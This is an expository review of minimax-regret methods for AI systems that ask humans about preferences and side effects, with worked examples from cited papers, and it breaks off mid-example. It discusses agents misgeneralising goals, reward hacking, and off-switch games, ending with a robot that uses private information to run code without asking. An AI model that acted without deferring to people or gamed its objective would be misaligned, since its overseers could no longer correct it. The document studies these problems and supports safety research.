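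Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues put roughly that kind of question to real people in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. Each question showed two sets of results for the US heart-transplant system, described by six measures, including years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and access for disadvantaged patients. Participants said which set they preferred or that it was too close to call. The 26 people who finished answered about 40 questions each, ranging from 17 to 74. Those who dropped out did so after about eight.

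The researchers then asked each participant ten more questions chosen at random. The utilities they had learned predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers, or 80 per cent excluding "too close to call" answers. Some of the wrong predictions may be due to careless answers, and some may occur because a weighted sum is too simple a model of what people want. Either way, a method that treats each answer as an exact constraint would sometimes rule out the person's true preferences. The participants came from academic communities, so other people might be less patient or less consistent.

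### A safe policy is not a learned reward function

The correct reward function may still be very uncertain even when minimax regret reaches zero. If the robot's owner says that tidying is worth at least 5, the robot should tidy on both days, and its maximum regret is 0. But w could still be anywhere from 5 to 10.

This matters if the available policies change. Suppose the robot learns to wash the car, which is worth 8 a day. If w is 5, tidying twice is worth only 10 and washing the car twice is worth 16, so tidying twice could now fall short by 6. Even the safest plan, one day of tidying and one of washing, has a maximum regret of 3. The earlier guarantee was correct, but it covered only cleaning and tidying.

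Regret bounds don't generally transfer in this way, and the set of possible transplant policies changes with the patients, the supply of donor hearts and clinical practice. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore chose to learn each person's weights on the six measures instead. They also wanted to combine the views of many people. The 26 participants' weights are easy to average, while a list of 26 safe policies would not provide a way to combine their views.

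A good estimate of the weights does carry over from one menu of options to another. Suppose the true and estimated weights are both scaled to length 1 and differ by a distance of at most ε. The estimated utility of any set of results, also scaled to length 1, is then wrong by at most ε. A system that picks the best option by its estimate might overrate that option by ε and underrate the truly best one by ε, so it loses at most 2ε on any menu of such results. In the transplant study ε was 0.05, so the loss was at most 0.1, provided that people answered accurately.

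There is one case in which low regret does mean that the system has learned the weights. Suppose every set of results of length 1 is available, including ones that no real policy could achieve. A person with weights u then likes best the results that are proportional to her weights, which are worth u · u = 1 to her. If the system guesses that her weights are v, it recommends results worth v · u. Her regret is

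1 − v · u = ½ × (distance between u and v)²

With such a rich menu, any error in the weights causes some loss, so the system can make regret small only by learning the weights. To get the distance below 0.05, it would have to get maximum regret below 0.00125. A real menu is usually much sparser, so the same policy can be best for many different reward functions. That is why Regan and Boutilier's system could stop while most of its uncertainty remained.

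Zilberstein and colleagues used this formula to adapt minimax regret to their own aim of learning weights, then compared it with their algorithm on 20 simulated users. Their algorithm needed fewer questions. The comparison is fair for that aim, but it gives little evidence of how quickly minimax regret finds a good policy from a fixed set, which is what it was designed to do.

The choice between the two aims depends partly on the number of unknowns. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed to learn the weights grows at least in proportion to the number of measures. Learning six weights took about 40 questions. Learning 900 separate rewards would take thousands, so a system with a reward for every state and action has good reason to settle for a safe policy.

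The extra knowledge was useful in their case. They averaged the participants' weights and trained a policy to maximise the resulting utility. In a simulation using patient records from April to December 2019, the policy achieved 95 per cent of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 per cent for the current US policy. But the score uses the same weights as the training, so it shows that the training worked and doesn't test whether the participants would approve of the policy.

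### Faster calculations and small sets of policies

Later researchers extended minimax regret to tasks where the effects of actions are uncertain as well as the rewards. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a treatment plan for a patient who may not respond as an average patient does.

They found a way to break regret into steps. For any fixed set of rewards and probabilities, each action has a gap, which is what the user loses if the system takes that action now and acts perfectly afterwards. A policy's regret is the expected sum of its gaps. In the robot example, if w is 10, each day of cleaning has a gap of 5, so cleaning twice has a regret of 10. This lets a program calculate regret by working backwards from the end of the task.

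The adversary could still choose different rewards at different steps. Rigter and colleagues report that their method is exact when the uncertainties are independent, meaning that knowing the facts about one action in one state gives no information about any other. When the uncertainties are linked, the method overstates regret. To reduce this error, they let the adversary change its choice only every n steps. With n = 1, the robot's plan of one chore each has an apparent regret of 10. With n = 2, the adversary has to keep the same w on both days, and the regret falls to the correct value of 5. A larger n gives a more accurate result but takes longer to compute.

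For a system that decides when to ask, this error is safer than the one in Regan and Boutilier's approximation, because overstating regret leads to unnecessary questions, while understating it can lead the system to act when it should have asked.

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, consider a designer who prepares several policies in advance and picks one once the true model is known. A rescue team, for instance, might train for two plans and choose between them after seeing which roads are blocked. The designer wants the set of k policies with the smallest worst-case regret, assuming that someone will always pick the best policy in the set. This worst-case regret is the setwise maximum regret of a shortlist, applied to policies instead of flats.

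In their tests, going from one policy to two always reduced regret the most. It eliminated regret in two of the benchmark problems and reduced it substantially in the others. The robot example shows how this can happen. A single plan has to be a compromise with a maximum regret of 5, but if the owner can choose between cleaning twice and tidying twice, her regret is 0.

This suggests that, instead of asking a long series of questions about rewards, a system could prepare two or three policies and ask the user which she wants. That would work only if she could tell which was best for her. Lutz and colleagues assume that the true model is revealed before the choice, and they did not test the method with users. A person's preferences are also harder to check than the unknowns in most of their problems, which are facts about the environment, such as the position of an obstacle.

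Lutz and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-hard even for a single policy, so probably no method can solve every large case quickly. Their program found the lowest regret in 11 of 13 single-policy problems within five minutes and proved its answer optimal in nine. On a taxi-driving problem, its policy had a maximum regret of 12.5, compared with 38.9 for a three-step version of Rigter and colleagues' method.

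The proof applies to policies that never randomise, and its possible models differ in the effects of actions, not in the rewards. The calculation is much easier if a system knows the effects of its actions, can randomise, and has a short list of possible reward functions. It can first find the best value under each reward function and then solve one linear program, which is Regan and Boutilier's master problem with a complete list. An assistant that considers 20 possible goals for its user could therefore easily compute minimax regret in a task of moderate size.

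### Training an agent that might learn the wrong goal

In all of this work, a program plans with reward functions that it can write down. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) may learn to pursue something that merely coincided with the rewards during training, even if its designer supplied the right ones. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated mouse that gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, the mouse may learn to run to the corner and ignore the cheese.

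Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because it maximises the average reward. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1 per cent of the mazes, and the reward in each maze is at most 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. But in one of those mazes, its regret could be close to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore train the agent against an adversary that searches for the mazes where the agent's regret is highest. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary will keep giving it mazes where the cheese isn't in the corner.

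They prove that this works if the training is good enough. The mouse can see the whole maze, so one policy could be optimal in every maze, which makes the minimax regret zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within ε of that minimum can lose at most ε in any maze, however common that maze is once the agent is in use. Maximin does not offer the same protection. If one maze has no route to the cheese, every policy's worst-case score is zero, so a maximin adversary can keep choosing that maze, and the mouse then learns nothing.

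The experiments used three kinds of simulated maze. With ordinary training, the agent learned the wrong goal in two of them until about 10 per cent of the training mazes distinguished it from the right one. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods avoided learning the wrong goal when 1 per cent of the training mazes distinguished the two goals. The strongest method avoided it in all three kinds of maze, even when only one training maze in 100,000 did so.

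That method was given the exact best score for each maze, which a real system would usually have to estimate. When the estimate was the highest score the agent had achieved so far, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training on the most complicated task, collecting keys to open chests. The agent rarely did well by chance in the mazes that mattered, so the estimated best score was too low and the method underestimated the agent's regret.

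Abdel Sadek and colleagues' adversary chooses the environment, whereas Regan and Boutilier's chooses the reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the designer's rewards are correct even in the rare situations that the adversary finds. If the rewards are wrong there, the method will train the agent on those mistakes.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) analyses a system that uses human feedback to correct a faulty reward function. The system learns by comparing the behaviour of a reference policy with that of the policy its current reward function recommends. The analysis puts an upper bound on cumulative regret, the total loss over the whole learning process, but not on how bad any one policy could be, so the system could not use it to decide when it was safe to stop asking.

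Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in rare situations. An adversary that searches for high regret might then help choose questions for the designer as well as train the agent. It would find situations in which two plausible goals call for very different behaviour, and the designer could say what the agent should do in them.

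## Asking permission before causing side effects

A robot can do damage even when its reward function describes the task correctly. Someone who asks it to clean the kitchen may not think to tell it to keep the back door shut so the cat can't get out. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, study a robot that knows its task and the effects of its actions but doesn't know which side effects its user would mind. The robot may change something only if it knows the user allows the change. Minimax regret has a smaller role here than in the earlier methods, because it determines only what the robot asks about.

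### Free, locked and unknown features

A feature is one aspect of the world's state, such as whether a door is open or where a box stands. The user has a view about which features the robot may change, but the robot knows only part of it. It therefore sorts the features into three groups:

- **Free features** are those it knows it may change, such as its own position.
- **Locked features** are those it knows it must never change, such as the position of a priceless vase.
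- **Unknown features** are the rest. The user would either allow the robot to change them or not, but it doesn't know which.

Until the user says otherwise, the robot treats every unknown feature as locked. The best policy it can follow under this restriction is its safely optimal policy. In terms of the visitation frequencies f(s, a) used for reward uncertainty, this is the policy that maximises r · f subject to

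f(s, a) = 0 for every action a in every state s where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value

The robot can find this policy by linear programming, without calculating any regret. The restriction also applies regardless of how much is at stake. When deleting an old folder could gain the user 1,000 or lose her 10, and asking would lose her 12, the assistant that minimised maximum regret deleted the folder without asking, but Zhang and colleagues' robot would leave it alone.

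This caution can make the robot slow, and there may be no safe policy that completes the task. Asking about every unknown feature would avoid unnecessary caution, but Zhang and colleagues think this would be unbearably tedious for users. They mostly consider a robot that can interrupt the user once, to ask about k features. The user says which of them the robot may change, and the robot then follows the safely optimal policy given that answer.

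### The carpet, the doors and the boxes

In Zhang and colleagues' example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and would dirty it. The robot could instead go through door 1, which is already open, push box 1 or box 2 out of the way and open door 2, but the boxes might contain something fragile. It could also walk round the boxes and open door 2.

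Suppose there is also a long detour that changes no unknown feature, and that the routes have these values (the numbers are invented):

| Route | Unknown features it changes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 10 |
| Past box 1 | Box 1, door 2 | 8 |
| Past box 2 | Box 2, door 2 | 7 |
| Round the boxes | Door 2 | 4 |
| Long detour | None | 0 |

The robot first looks for the dominating policies, which are those that would be safely optimal under some combination of permissions. It starts by supposing that every unknown feature is free, then locks the features it would have changed:

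1. With nothing locked, the best route is across the carpet.
2. With the carpet locked, the best route is past box 1.
3. With the carpet and box 1 locked, it is past box 2.
4. With the carpet and door 2 locked, only the detour is left.
5. With the carpet and both boxes locked, the best route is round the boxes.

Together, these routes change four unknown features, which are the relevant ones. The robot never asks about box 3 or door 3, which are irrelevant because it would not touch them whatever the user allowed.

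Four features can be locked in 16 combinations, but the robot solves only the five above. It can skip every other combination that leaves the carpet free, for example, because crossing the carpet is still best. In the worst case, the work doubles with each additional relevant feature, but irrelevant features don't have this effect.

### Regret between questions

The robot now has to choose k of the relevant features to ask about. Let C be the set of unknown features that the user would allow it to change, and let u(q, C) be the value of the safely optimal policy after she answers question q. The pairwise maximum regret of asking q instead of q′ is

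PMR(q, q′) = max over C of [u(q′, C) − u(q, C)]

The maximum regret of a question q is its largest pairwise regret against any other question about k features, and the robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

If k is 2, there are six possible questions. The adversary picks the permissions and the rival question that make the robot's choice look worst.

| Features in the question | Features the adversary makes free | Value after the best rival question | Value after this question | Maximum regret |
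|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet, door 2 | Box 1, door 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Carpet, box 1 | Box 1, door 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Carpet, box 2 | Box 1, door 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Door 2, box 1 | Carpet | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Door 2, box 2 | Carpet | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Box 1, box 2 | Carpet | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The robot asks about the carpet and door 2. Permission to move a box is useless without permission to open the door behind it.

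This regret measures how much better another question could have been, rather than another policy. Suppose the robot can ask about only one feature. The best choice is the carpet, with a maximum regret of 4, because asking about door 2 might have gained 4. If the user would allow everything except the carpet, the robot takes the detour, worth 0, even though the route past box 1 is worth 8 to her. The calculation leaves out this loss of 8 because no question about a single feature could have let the robot take that route. A small regret between questions is therefore not a reason to stop asking, whereas a small minimax regret was one when the system was recommending a flat.

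### Skipping most of the comparisons

Comparing every pair of questions under every set of permissions would take too long in a large problem. Zhang and colleagues show that the adversary only has to consider dominating policies that change at most k unknown features. The adversary picks one of these policies, makes the features it changes free, and locks the rest, so that permissions unrelated to that policy can't help the robot.

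The algorithm also avoids evaluating many of the possible questions. It starts with one question, finds the adversary's route, and adds the features on that route to a short list. It considers only questions made from features on the list, and it stops when it has considered all of them and the adversary's routes add no new features.

In the example, the robot might begin with the carpet and door 2. The adversary's route goes past box 1, so the robot adds box 1 to the list. The other two pairs on the list lead to routes past box 1 or across the carpet, so they add no new features. The robot can then stop without considering any of the three questions that include box 2.

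A second shortcut rules out questions one at a time. Once the robot has found the adversary's route against one question, it checks which features on that route another question covers. If the first question already covered them all, the other can't have a lower maximum regret, so the robot skips it.

The robot uses these calculations only to choose its question. Its safety depends on the policy it carries out afterwards, so Zhang and colleagues can use rough approximations in larger problems without weakening the safety guarantee. A poor approximation may lead to an unhelpful question, but the robot still won't change anything without permission.

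### The grid experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 6 by 6 grid, where a robot started in the bottom left corner and had to reach a switch in the top right. They placed ten carpets at random, keeping the left column and top row clear to guarantee one safe path, and didn't tell the robot which carpets it was allowed to dirty. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty, while every other square carried a random penalty between 0 and 1, so permission to cross a carpet could lower the robot's total penalty. The robot could ask one question before moving. They ran 1,500 trials with the carpets in different places.

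They compared the minimax-regret question with random questions, no question, and a greedy heuristic adapted from Viappiani and Boutilier's chain of adversaries. The heuristic repeatedly finds the route the robot would most regret being unable to take, then adds that route's features to the question. On their scale, 0 meant a question was as good as the best one, and 1 meant it was as bad as asking nothing.

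The minimax-regret method was guaranteed to score 0, because the score was based on the quantity it minimises, so the alternatives' scores are more informative. For small k, the greedy heuristic often found the best features too. It did worse as k grew, but when k approached the total number of carpets, every way of choosing a question did well.

The benefit of careful selection also depended on how many carpets were relevant. If k or fewer were relevant, the robot could ask about them all, so careful selection had no advantage. Even a random choice among the relevant carpets did well when there were slightly more than k. Careful selection helped most when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant, which allows 210 different questions.

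The greedy heuristic was faster to compute but could settle too early on which carpets to ask about. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three carpets and k = 2 in which the greedy question has a maximum regret of 10 and the best question has a maximum regret of 1. Four routes would produce these figures: one across carpets 1 and 2 worth 20, one across only carpet 1 worth 19, one across only carpet 3 worth 10, and a safe detour worth 0. The heuristic selects carpets 1 and 2 because the best route crosses both. If the user refuses carpet 1 but would have allowed carpet 3, the robot misses a gain of 10. If it asked about carpets 1 and 3 instead, its regret would be at most 1.

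Zhang and colleagues also measured average regret when each carpet had the same probability p of being free. The minimax-regret question did better at intermediate values of p, though the paper doesn't give figures for the difference. When p was very low, questions rarely helped, so it mattered little how the robot chose them. When p was close to 1, the greedy heuristic did about as well as minimax regret, because the user usually allowed the best route.

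That comparison doesn't show that minimax regret is better than choosing a question by its expected value. In the switch example, suppose the robot sees a 5 per cent chance that the user will let it dirty the carpet and, independently, a 90 per cent chance each that she will let it open door 2 and move box 1. Asking about the carpet and door 2 is worth 3.92 on average, while asking about door 2 and box 1 is worth 6.84, so a robot that trusts its prior should ask about door 2 and box 1.

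### When the robot has no safe route

The 2018 method for choosing questions starts from a safe policy and tries to improve on it. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, don't assume that the robot has a safe policy to start from. Every route to the switch may now change something that the robot doesn't know it is allowed to change. Standing still would be safe but useless, so they require that a safe policy also achieve the goal. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either finds such a policy or proves that none exists, in which case it tells the user that it can't do the task safely.

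The robot no longer uses minimax regret. It has a prior probability that each feature is free, and it tries to minimise the expected number of questions.

Suppose there are two routes. Both cross a rug, after which one requires the robot to move a box and the other requires it to open a door. The rug has a 50 per cent chance of being free, and the box and door have a 60 per cent chance each. The robot should ask about the rug first. If the user refuses, both routes are impossible and it can stop. If she agrees, it asks about the box and then, if necessary, the door. The expected number of questions is

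0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7

A robot could pick the route most likely to be safe, then ask about the feature on that route most likely to be free. It would start with the box or the door and need 2.24 questions on average.

Finding the exact best sequence of questions takes too much computation in large problems, so Zhang and colleagues use a score that counts progress towards proving either that a safe route exists or that none does. The robot needs a refusal on every route to prove that none is safe. To prove that a safe route exists, it needs permission for at least one feature in every blocking group, which is a minimal set of features whose refusal would close all the routes. Here the blocking groups are the rug alone, and the box and door together.

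Permission to dirty the rug deals with one of the two groups, and refusal rules out both routes, so the rug's score is 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. The box and door each score 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ½ = 0.5, so the robot correctly asks about the rug first.

This score can fail when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If the rug is 90 per cent likely to be free, and the box and door only 10 per cent likely each, the robot still starts with the rug and asks 2.71 questions on average. It would average only 2.09 if it started with the box and then asked about the door if she refused, because it will probably prove that there is no safe route. Zhang and colleagues' second score accounts for the probability of each outcome and finds the better order.

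In 6 by 6 grids with 10 to 14 carpets, the average number of questions was close to the smallest possible with either score. With 14 carpets, calculating the exact optimum took about 41 seconds per question, much longer than either score. Simpler rules did well mainly when permission was nearly always likely or nearly always unlikely.

A bad prior can do less harm in the 2020 method than in the off-switch game, where an overconfident robot may act without asking. It can waste the user's time, but it can't lead the robot to change anything without permission. The robot may settle for a safe route when the user would have allowed a much faster one. If the robot can still ask questions, Zhang and colleagues suggest using their earlier method to look for improvements.

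### A feature that nobody listed

Both methods assume that the robot has a suitable list of features, and the 2020 paper also states that the user must understand them. Suppose the designer of the robot in the switch example left the carpet off this list. In the robot's model, crossing that part of the floor changes only the robot's position, which is a free feature. The safely optimal policy is then to walk across the carpet, and asking the user a question could not lead to a better one. The robot dirties the carpet without asking, because the rule that unknown features are locked by default applies only to features on the list.

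Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, give a similar example of a robot that pushes a box across a rug because its model omits the effect on the rug. They object that methods of this kind assume some prior knowledge of how side effects occur. Adding the rug to the list would not be enough if the model still omitted that pushing a box over it makes it dirty. Even if the user told the robot to keep the rug clean, the robot would detect no conflict with its plan.

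*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) argues that no practical modelling technique can capture everything in a complex real-world setting. Locking unknown features therefore can't protect against every unwanted change, just as minimax regret can't protect a user whose true preferences are missing from the feasible set.

A longer list of features would help with some omissions. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, suggest that models learned from data may sometimes describe the world in enough detail for a planner to recognise side effects that its users hadn't thought of. But almost any movement disturbs some dust or wears the floor slightly. If a very detailed list includes these changes as separate unknown features, a robot that locks features by default may have no safe policy until it has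 asked about a great many of them. It could group them into questions a person can answer, such as "May I walk on the carpet?", but it would then need to know which small changes people care about.

An agent that receives instructions in ordinary language also has to notice what is missing before it can ask about it. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether language-model agents know when not to act, includes instructions that could be read in two ways. In one group of cases, no model pointed out the ambiguity, and the models happened to choose the less risky reading, which the paper calls "safety-by-luck". *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers for simulated users, found that only 24 per cent of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53 per cent were about something the user had already stated. These agents were not using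 Zhang and colleagues' method, but the results suggest that supplying the list of unknown features is a hard part of the problem in practice.

Saisubramanian and colleagues propose letting a robot learn, after people start using it, about side effects that nobody listed in advance. It could learn from corrections or from users' approval of particular actions, if its description of the world can represent the damage. Alternatively, a person could rearrange the environment so that the robot's usual behaviour does less harm. These proposals are meant only for side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, since the robot may cause some before anyone notices.

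*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) addresses irreversible mistakes by considering an agent that can ask a mentor at any step to show what the mentor would do. The agent's regret is the difference between its total reward and the total the mentor would obtain from the same starting state. If a robot asks before stepping on a rug, a mentor who walks around the rug can show it a safe action, even if neither of them has listed the rug as a feature.

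## When the human may be wrong

The argument for asking about the dinner invitation depended on the user's answer being reliable. But she might misread the message, forget another engagement or misjudge how tired she will be. Suppose, as before, that accepting is worth 10 if she really wants to go and −10 if she doesn't, and that asking lowers her payoff by 4. Whatever she wants, her answer is wrong with probability e, and the assistant does as she says.

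A wrong answer loses her 10, because she either misses a dinner she would have enjoyed or sits through one she doesn't enjoy. If e is the chance of an error, asking has an expected regret of 10e + 4 whether or not she wants to go. The thresholds below are calculated from this model.

### Error rates at which the assistant stops asking

Accepting and stopping each have a maximum regret of 10. An assistant that must make a definite choice therefore asks whenever 10e + 4 is below 10, which means whenever her error rate e is below 0.6. This limit makes no sense, because at 0.5 her answer carries no information, and above 0.5 the assistant would do better to do the opposite of what she says.

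At e = 0.5, asking lowers the maximum regret from 10 to 9 because her answer works like a coin toss, which the assistant can't predict. If the assistant could toss a coin itself, it would lower the maximum regret to 5 without interrupting her. An assistant that can randomise therefore asks only if 10e + 4 is below 5, which happens when e is below 0.1.

For a Bayesian assistant that gives her wanting to go a probability of p, asking is worth 10(p − e) − 4. This beats both accepting and stopping when

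e < min(p, 1 − p) − 0.4

At p = 0.5 the limit is again 0.1. If asking carried no penalty, the assistant would defer whenever e < min(p, 1 − p), that is, whenever the human was less likely to be wrong than its own best guess.

| Error rate | Worst expected regret of asking | Minimax regret, no coin | Minimax regret, coin allowed | Expected utility, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Ask | Ask | Ask |
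| 0.05 | 4.5 | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| 0.3 | 7 | Ask | Toss a fair coin | Don't ask |
| 0.55 | 9.5 | Ask | Toss a fair coin | Don't ask |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 14 | Accept or stop | Toss a fair coin | Depends on the average rate it expects |

In the last row, the assistant has no idea how reliable she is. The imaginary adversary can then make her wrong every time, which gives asking a maximum regret of 14, so the assistant no longer defers to her. Even with no penalty for asking, the maximum regret would be 10, which is no better than accepting or stopping outright and twice that of the coin.

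Only her highest possible error rate matters, though. If the assistant knows that she is wrong at most 5 per cent of the time, the maximum regret of asking is 4.5, so the assistant asks. It doesn't need a prior over her preferences, but it does need an upper limit on how often she errs.

Unequal stakes make that limit much stricter, because the adversary picks the case in which a mistake does more harm. The worst expected regret of asking is then c + e · max(G, L). For the old folder, with a gain of 10 and a possible loss of 1,000, an assistant that can't randomise asks at a cost of 4 only if the error rate is below 0.6 per cent. Above that, it leaves the folder alone without asking. An assistant that can randomise asks about half the time when the error rate is 1 per cent. A Bayesian assistant that is 90 per cent sure she wants the folder gone would ask at error rates up to about 4.6 per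 cent.

### What a false answer does to the feasible set

These calculations average over the user's possible mistakes. The elicitation loop doesn't, because it treats each answer as a fact.

A tenant might care more about quiet than about her commute, with w = 0.3. Flat A is worth 3 to her, flat B is worth 7 and flat C is worth 6. The system asks her to compare A with B, and she clicks on A by mistake. The system then rules out every w below 0.5, including hers. It recommends A with a calculated maximum regret of 1, but her actual loss would be 4.

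Under the current-solution strategy, the system then asks her to compare A with C. She truthfully picks C, so the system concludes that w is between 0.5 and 0.6, recommends C and stops with a minimax regret of 0, but she still loses 1. Asking her to compare B with C would have exposed the mistake, because her answer would have ruled out every remaining value of w. The strategy skips that question as redundant because B already looked worse than C for all of those values, and skipping redundant questions also means skipping the ones that would catch errors.

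If the system treats every answer as possibly false, it can't rule out any value of w, because any answer from the tenant that conflicts with it could be a mistake. Its minimax regret then stays at 4 however many questions it asks.

A middle course is to limit how wrong the answers can be. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) tests two kinds of limit. One allows each answer to conflict with the true utilities by a small amount and caps the total. Suppose the system takes the tenant's choice of A to mean only that A is worth at least B minus 1. It then keeps every w from 0.45 upwards, and its minimax regret is 1.5 instead of 1. This protects a tenant who confuses two flats of nearly equal value, but not the tenant who clicked on the wrong flat, because her answer was off by 4.

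The other kind of limit caps the number of false answers. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) considers a cap expressed as a share of all the comparisons. If the system knows that at most one answer is false, it can ask the tenant to compare A with B until she has given the same answer twice, which takes two or three questions. Her first answer could be the false one, so it leaves minimax regret at 4 by itself. A system that looks only one step ahead would therefore see no value in the question and would not ask it.

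Small inconsistencies seem manageable. When Vayanos and colleagues let simulated officials contradict their own priorities slightly, worst-case regret rose only mildly. But the researchers chose the size of the inconsistencies. A designer working with real people has to estimate it, and an estimate that is too low could again exclude the true preferences.

### Giving mistakes a probability

A Bayesian system can use a response model, which states how likely each answer is for a user with given preferences. Viappiani and Boutilier analyse three. In the noiseless model, the user always picks the option she prefers. In the constant model, she picks each of the others with some small fixed probability. In the logistic model, mistakes are more common when the options are close in value. For two options, the probability that she picks x over y is

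1 / (1 + exp(−γ[u(x) − u(y)]))

where a higher γ means fewer mistakes. If γ is 1, she picks the better of two flats 98 per cent of the time when their utilities differ by 4, but only 62 per cent of the time when they differ by 0.5.

With the constant and logistic models, later answers can correct an early mistake. The value of a question falls as mistakes become more likely. With a uniform prior on w, the EVOI of comparing A with B was 1.5 when answers were accurate, but it is 1 if the tenant errs 10 per cent of the time. At 30 per cent it reaches 0, because the system would recommend C whatever she said.

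Minimax regret can also use a known error rate if the system judges a whole plan in advance instead of deleting functions after each answer. Suppose the plan is to ask the tenant to compare A with B and recommend whichever she picks. If w is 0.5, A and B are both worth 5 and C is worth 6, so she loses 1 whether or not she makes a mistake. If w is 1, she loses 10 when she makes a mistake, which averages 10e for an error rate of e. The plan's worst expected regret is the larger of 1 and 10e, so an error rate of up to 10 per cent doesn't weaken the guarantee. Below 40 per cent, the plan still beats recommending C without asking.

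This guarantee is an average, so a tenant who cares only about her commute could still click on the wrong flat and lose 10, though such a costly slip is very unlikely under the logistic model. With γ at 1, the average loss from mistakes in choosing between two flats is at most 0.28, which occurs when their utilities differ by about 1.3. Viappiani and Boutilier use this limit on the loss to show that the best shortlist is still close to the best question when answers are noisy.

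Asking again can help too. Suppose the dinner guest errs 20 per cent of the time, and the assistant asks twice, then a third time if her answers differ. If her mistakes are independent, following the majority lowers the error rate to about 10 per cent and takes 2.3 questions on average. This reduces her worst expected regret if each question adds less than about 0.7 to that regret. But it doesn't correct a lasting misunderstanding, such as believing the dinner is on a different night, because she will give the same wrong answer each time.

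### Imperfect humans in the off-switch game

In the original off-switch game, a robot that is uncertain about a rational human's preferences always has an incentive to defer. Benavoli and colleagues examine what happens when the human makes mistakes. In their version, she first tells the robot how she ranks various pairs of options. From this the robot estimates her utility function, including how uncertain the estimate is. It can then carry out a new option, keep the status quo or let her choose between them. When she chooses, she compares the two utilities with some random noise added to each. They prove the following, assuming that messages are free:

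| | Human never errs | Human sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is certain of her utilities | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is never best |
| Robot is uncertain | Deferring is always best | Deferring is best if her errors are small enough compared with the robot's uncertainty |

The bottom right case is the realistic one. Their condition for it becomes simpler if we write it in terms of the new option's advantage over the status quo. Let m be the robot's average estimate of this advantage, s the standard deviation of the estimate, and σ the standard deviation of the noise on each option. With t = √(s² + 2σ²), deferring is worth

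m · Φ(m/t) + (s²/t) · φ(m/t)

more than the status quo, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ gives the probability below a point. The robot should defer if this is at least as large as both m and 0.

One example is a robot that suggests a new risotto recipe. Suppose it thinks the recipe is better than the human's usual one by 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If she judges perfectly, deferring to her beats using the new recipe without asking by 0.40 units. If σ, the noise in her judgement, is 2, the advantage falls to 0.06, and if σ is 3, deferring is worse by 0.08. If the robot thought the two recipes were equally good on average, it would defer however noisy her judgement was, because even a slight tendency to choose correctly would be an improvement.

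Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 human utility functions, giving the robot 30 noisy comparisons for each. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, as the theorem implies. Three robots that represented their uncertainty in different ways sometimes deferred, and they made broadly similar decisions. The analysis assumes that the robot and the human have the same prior, which the researchers say is unlikely in real applications. They also count any failure to defer as disabling the off-switch, although a robot that uses a recipe without asking need not resist being switched off.

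Some apparent mistakes come from the way people are questioned. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a human who judges options by two standards that she can't reduce to one. If she has to pick between two options, each better by a different standard, she may weigh the standards slightly differently each time. Her choices then look noisy to the robot, and a robot certain of her utilities would not defer to her. If she can say that the options are incomparable, the robot never has a clearly better alternative to deferring to her, provided she makes no other errors. Benavoli and his colleagues point out that the comparisons used to train language models usually force people to choose.

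Forced choices can lead a set-based system to treat a person's indecision as precise information about their preferences. Suppose the tenant is torn between commute and quiet, and says one day that she prefers A to B and the next day that she prefers B to A. Only w = 0.5 satisfies both constraints, so the system recommends C with a minimax regret of 0.

### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

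A human who reasons perfectly can still give the wrong answer because she lacks information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, study this case with a partially observable off-switch game, in which the robot and the human each see only part of the situation. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether the code it has obtained was written for the older version or the newer one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

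| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always asks, the user refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where the average is 2. The expected payoff is 1. If the robot instead runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, the user still responds the same way to each version, but the expected payoff rises to 7/4.

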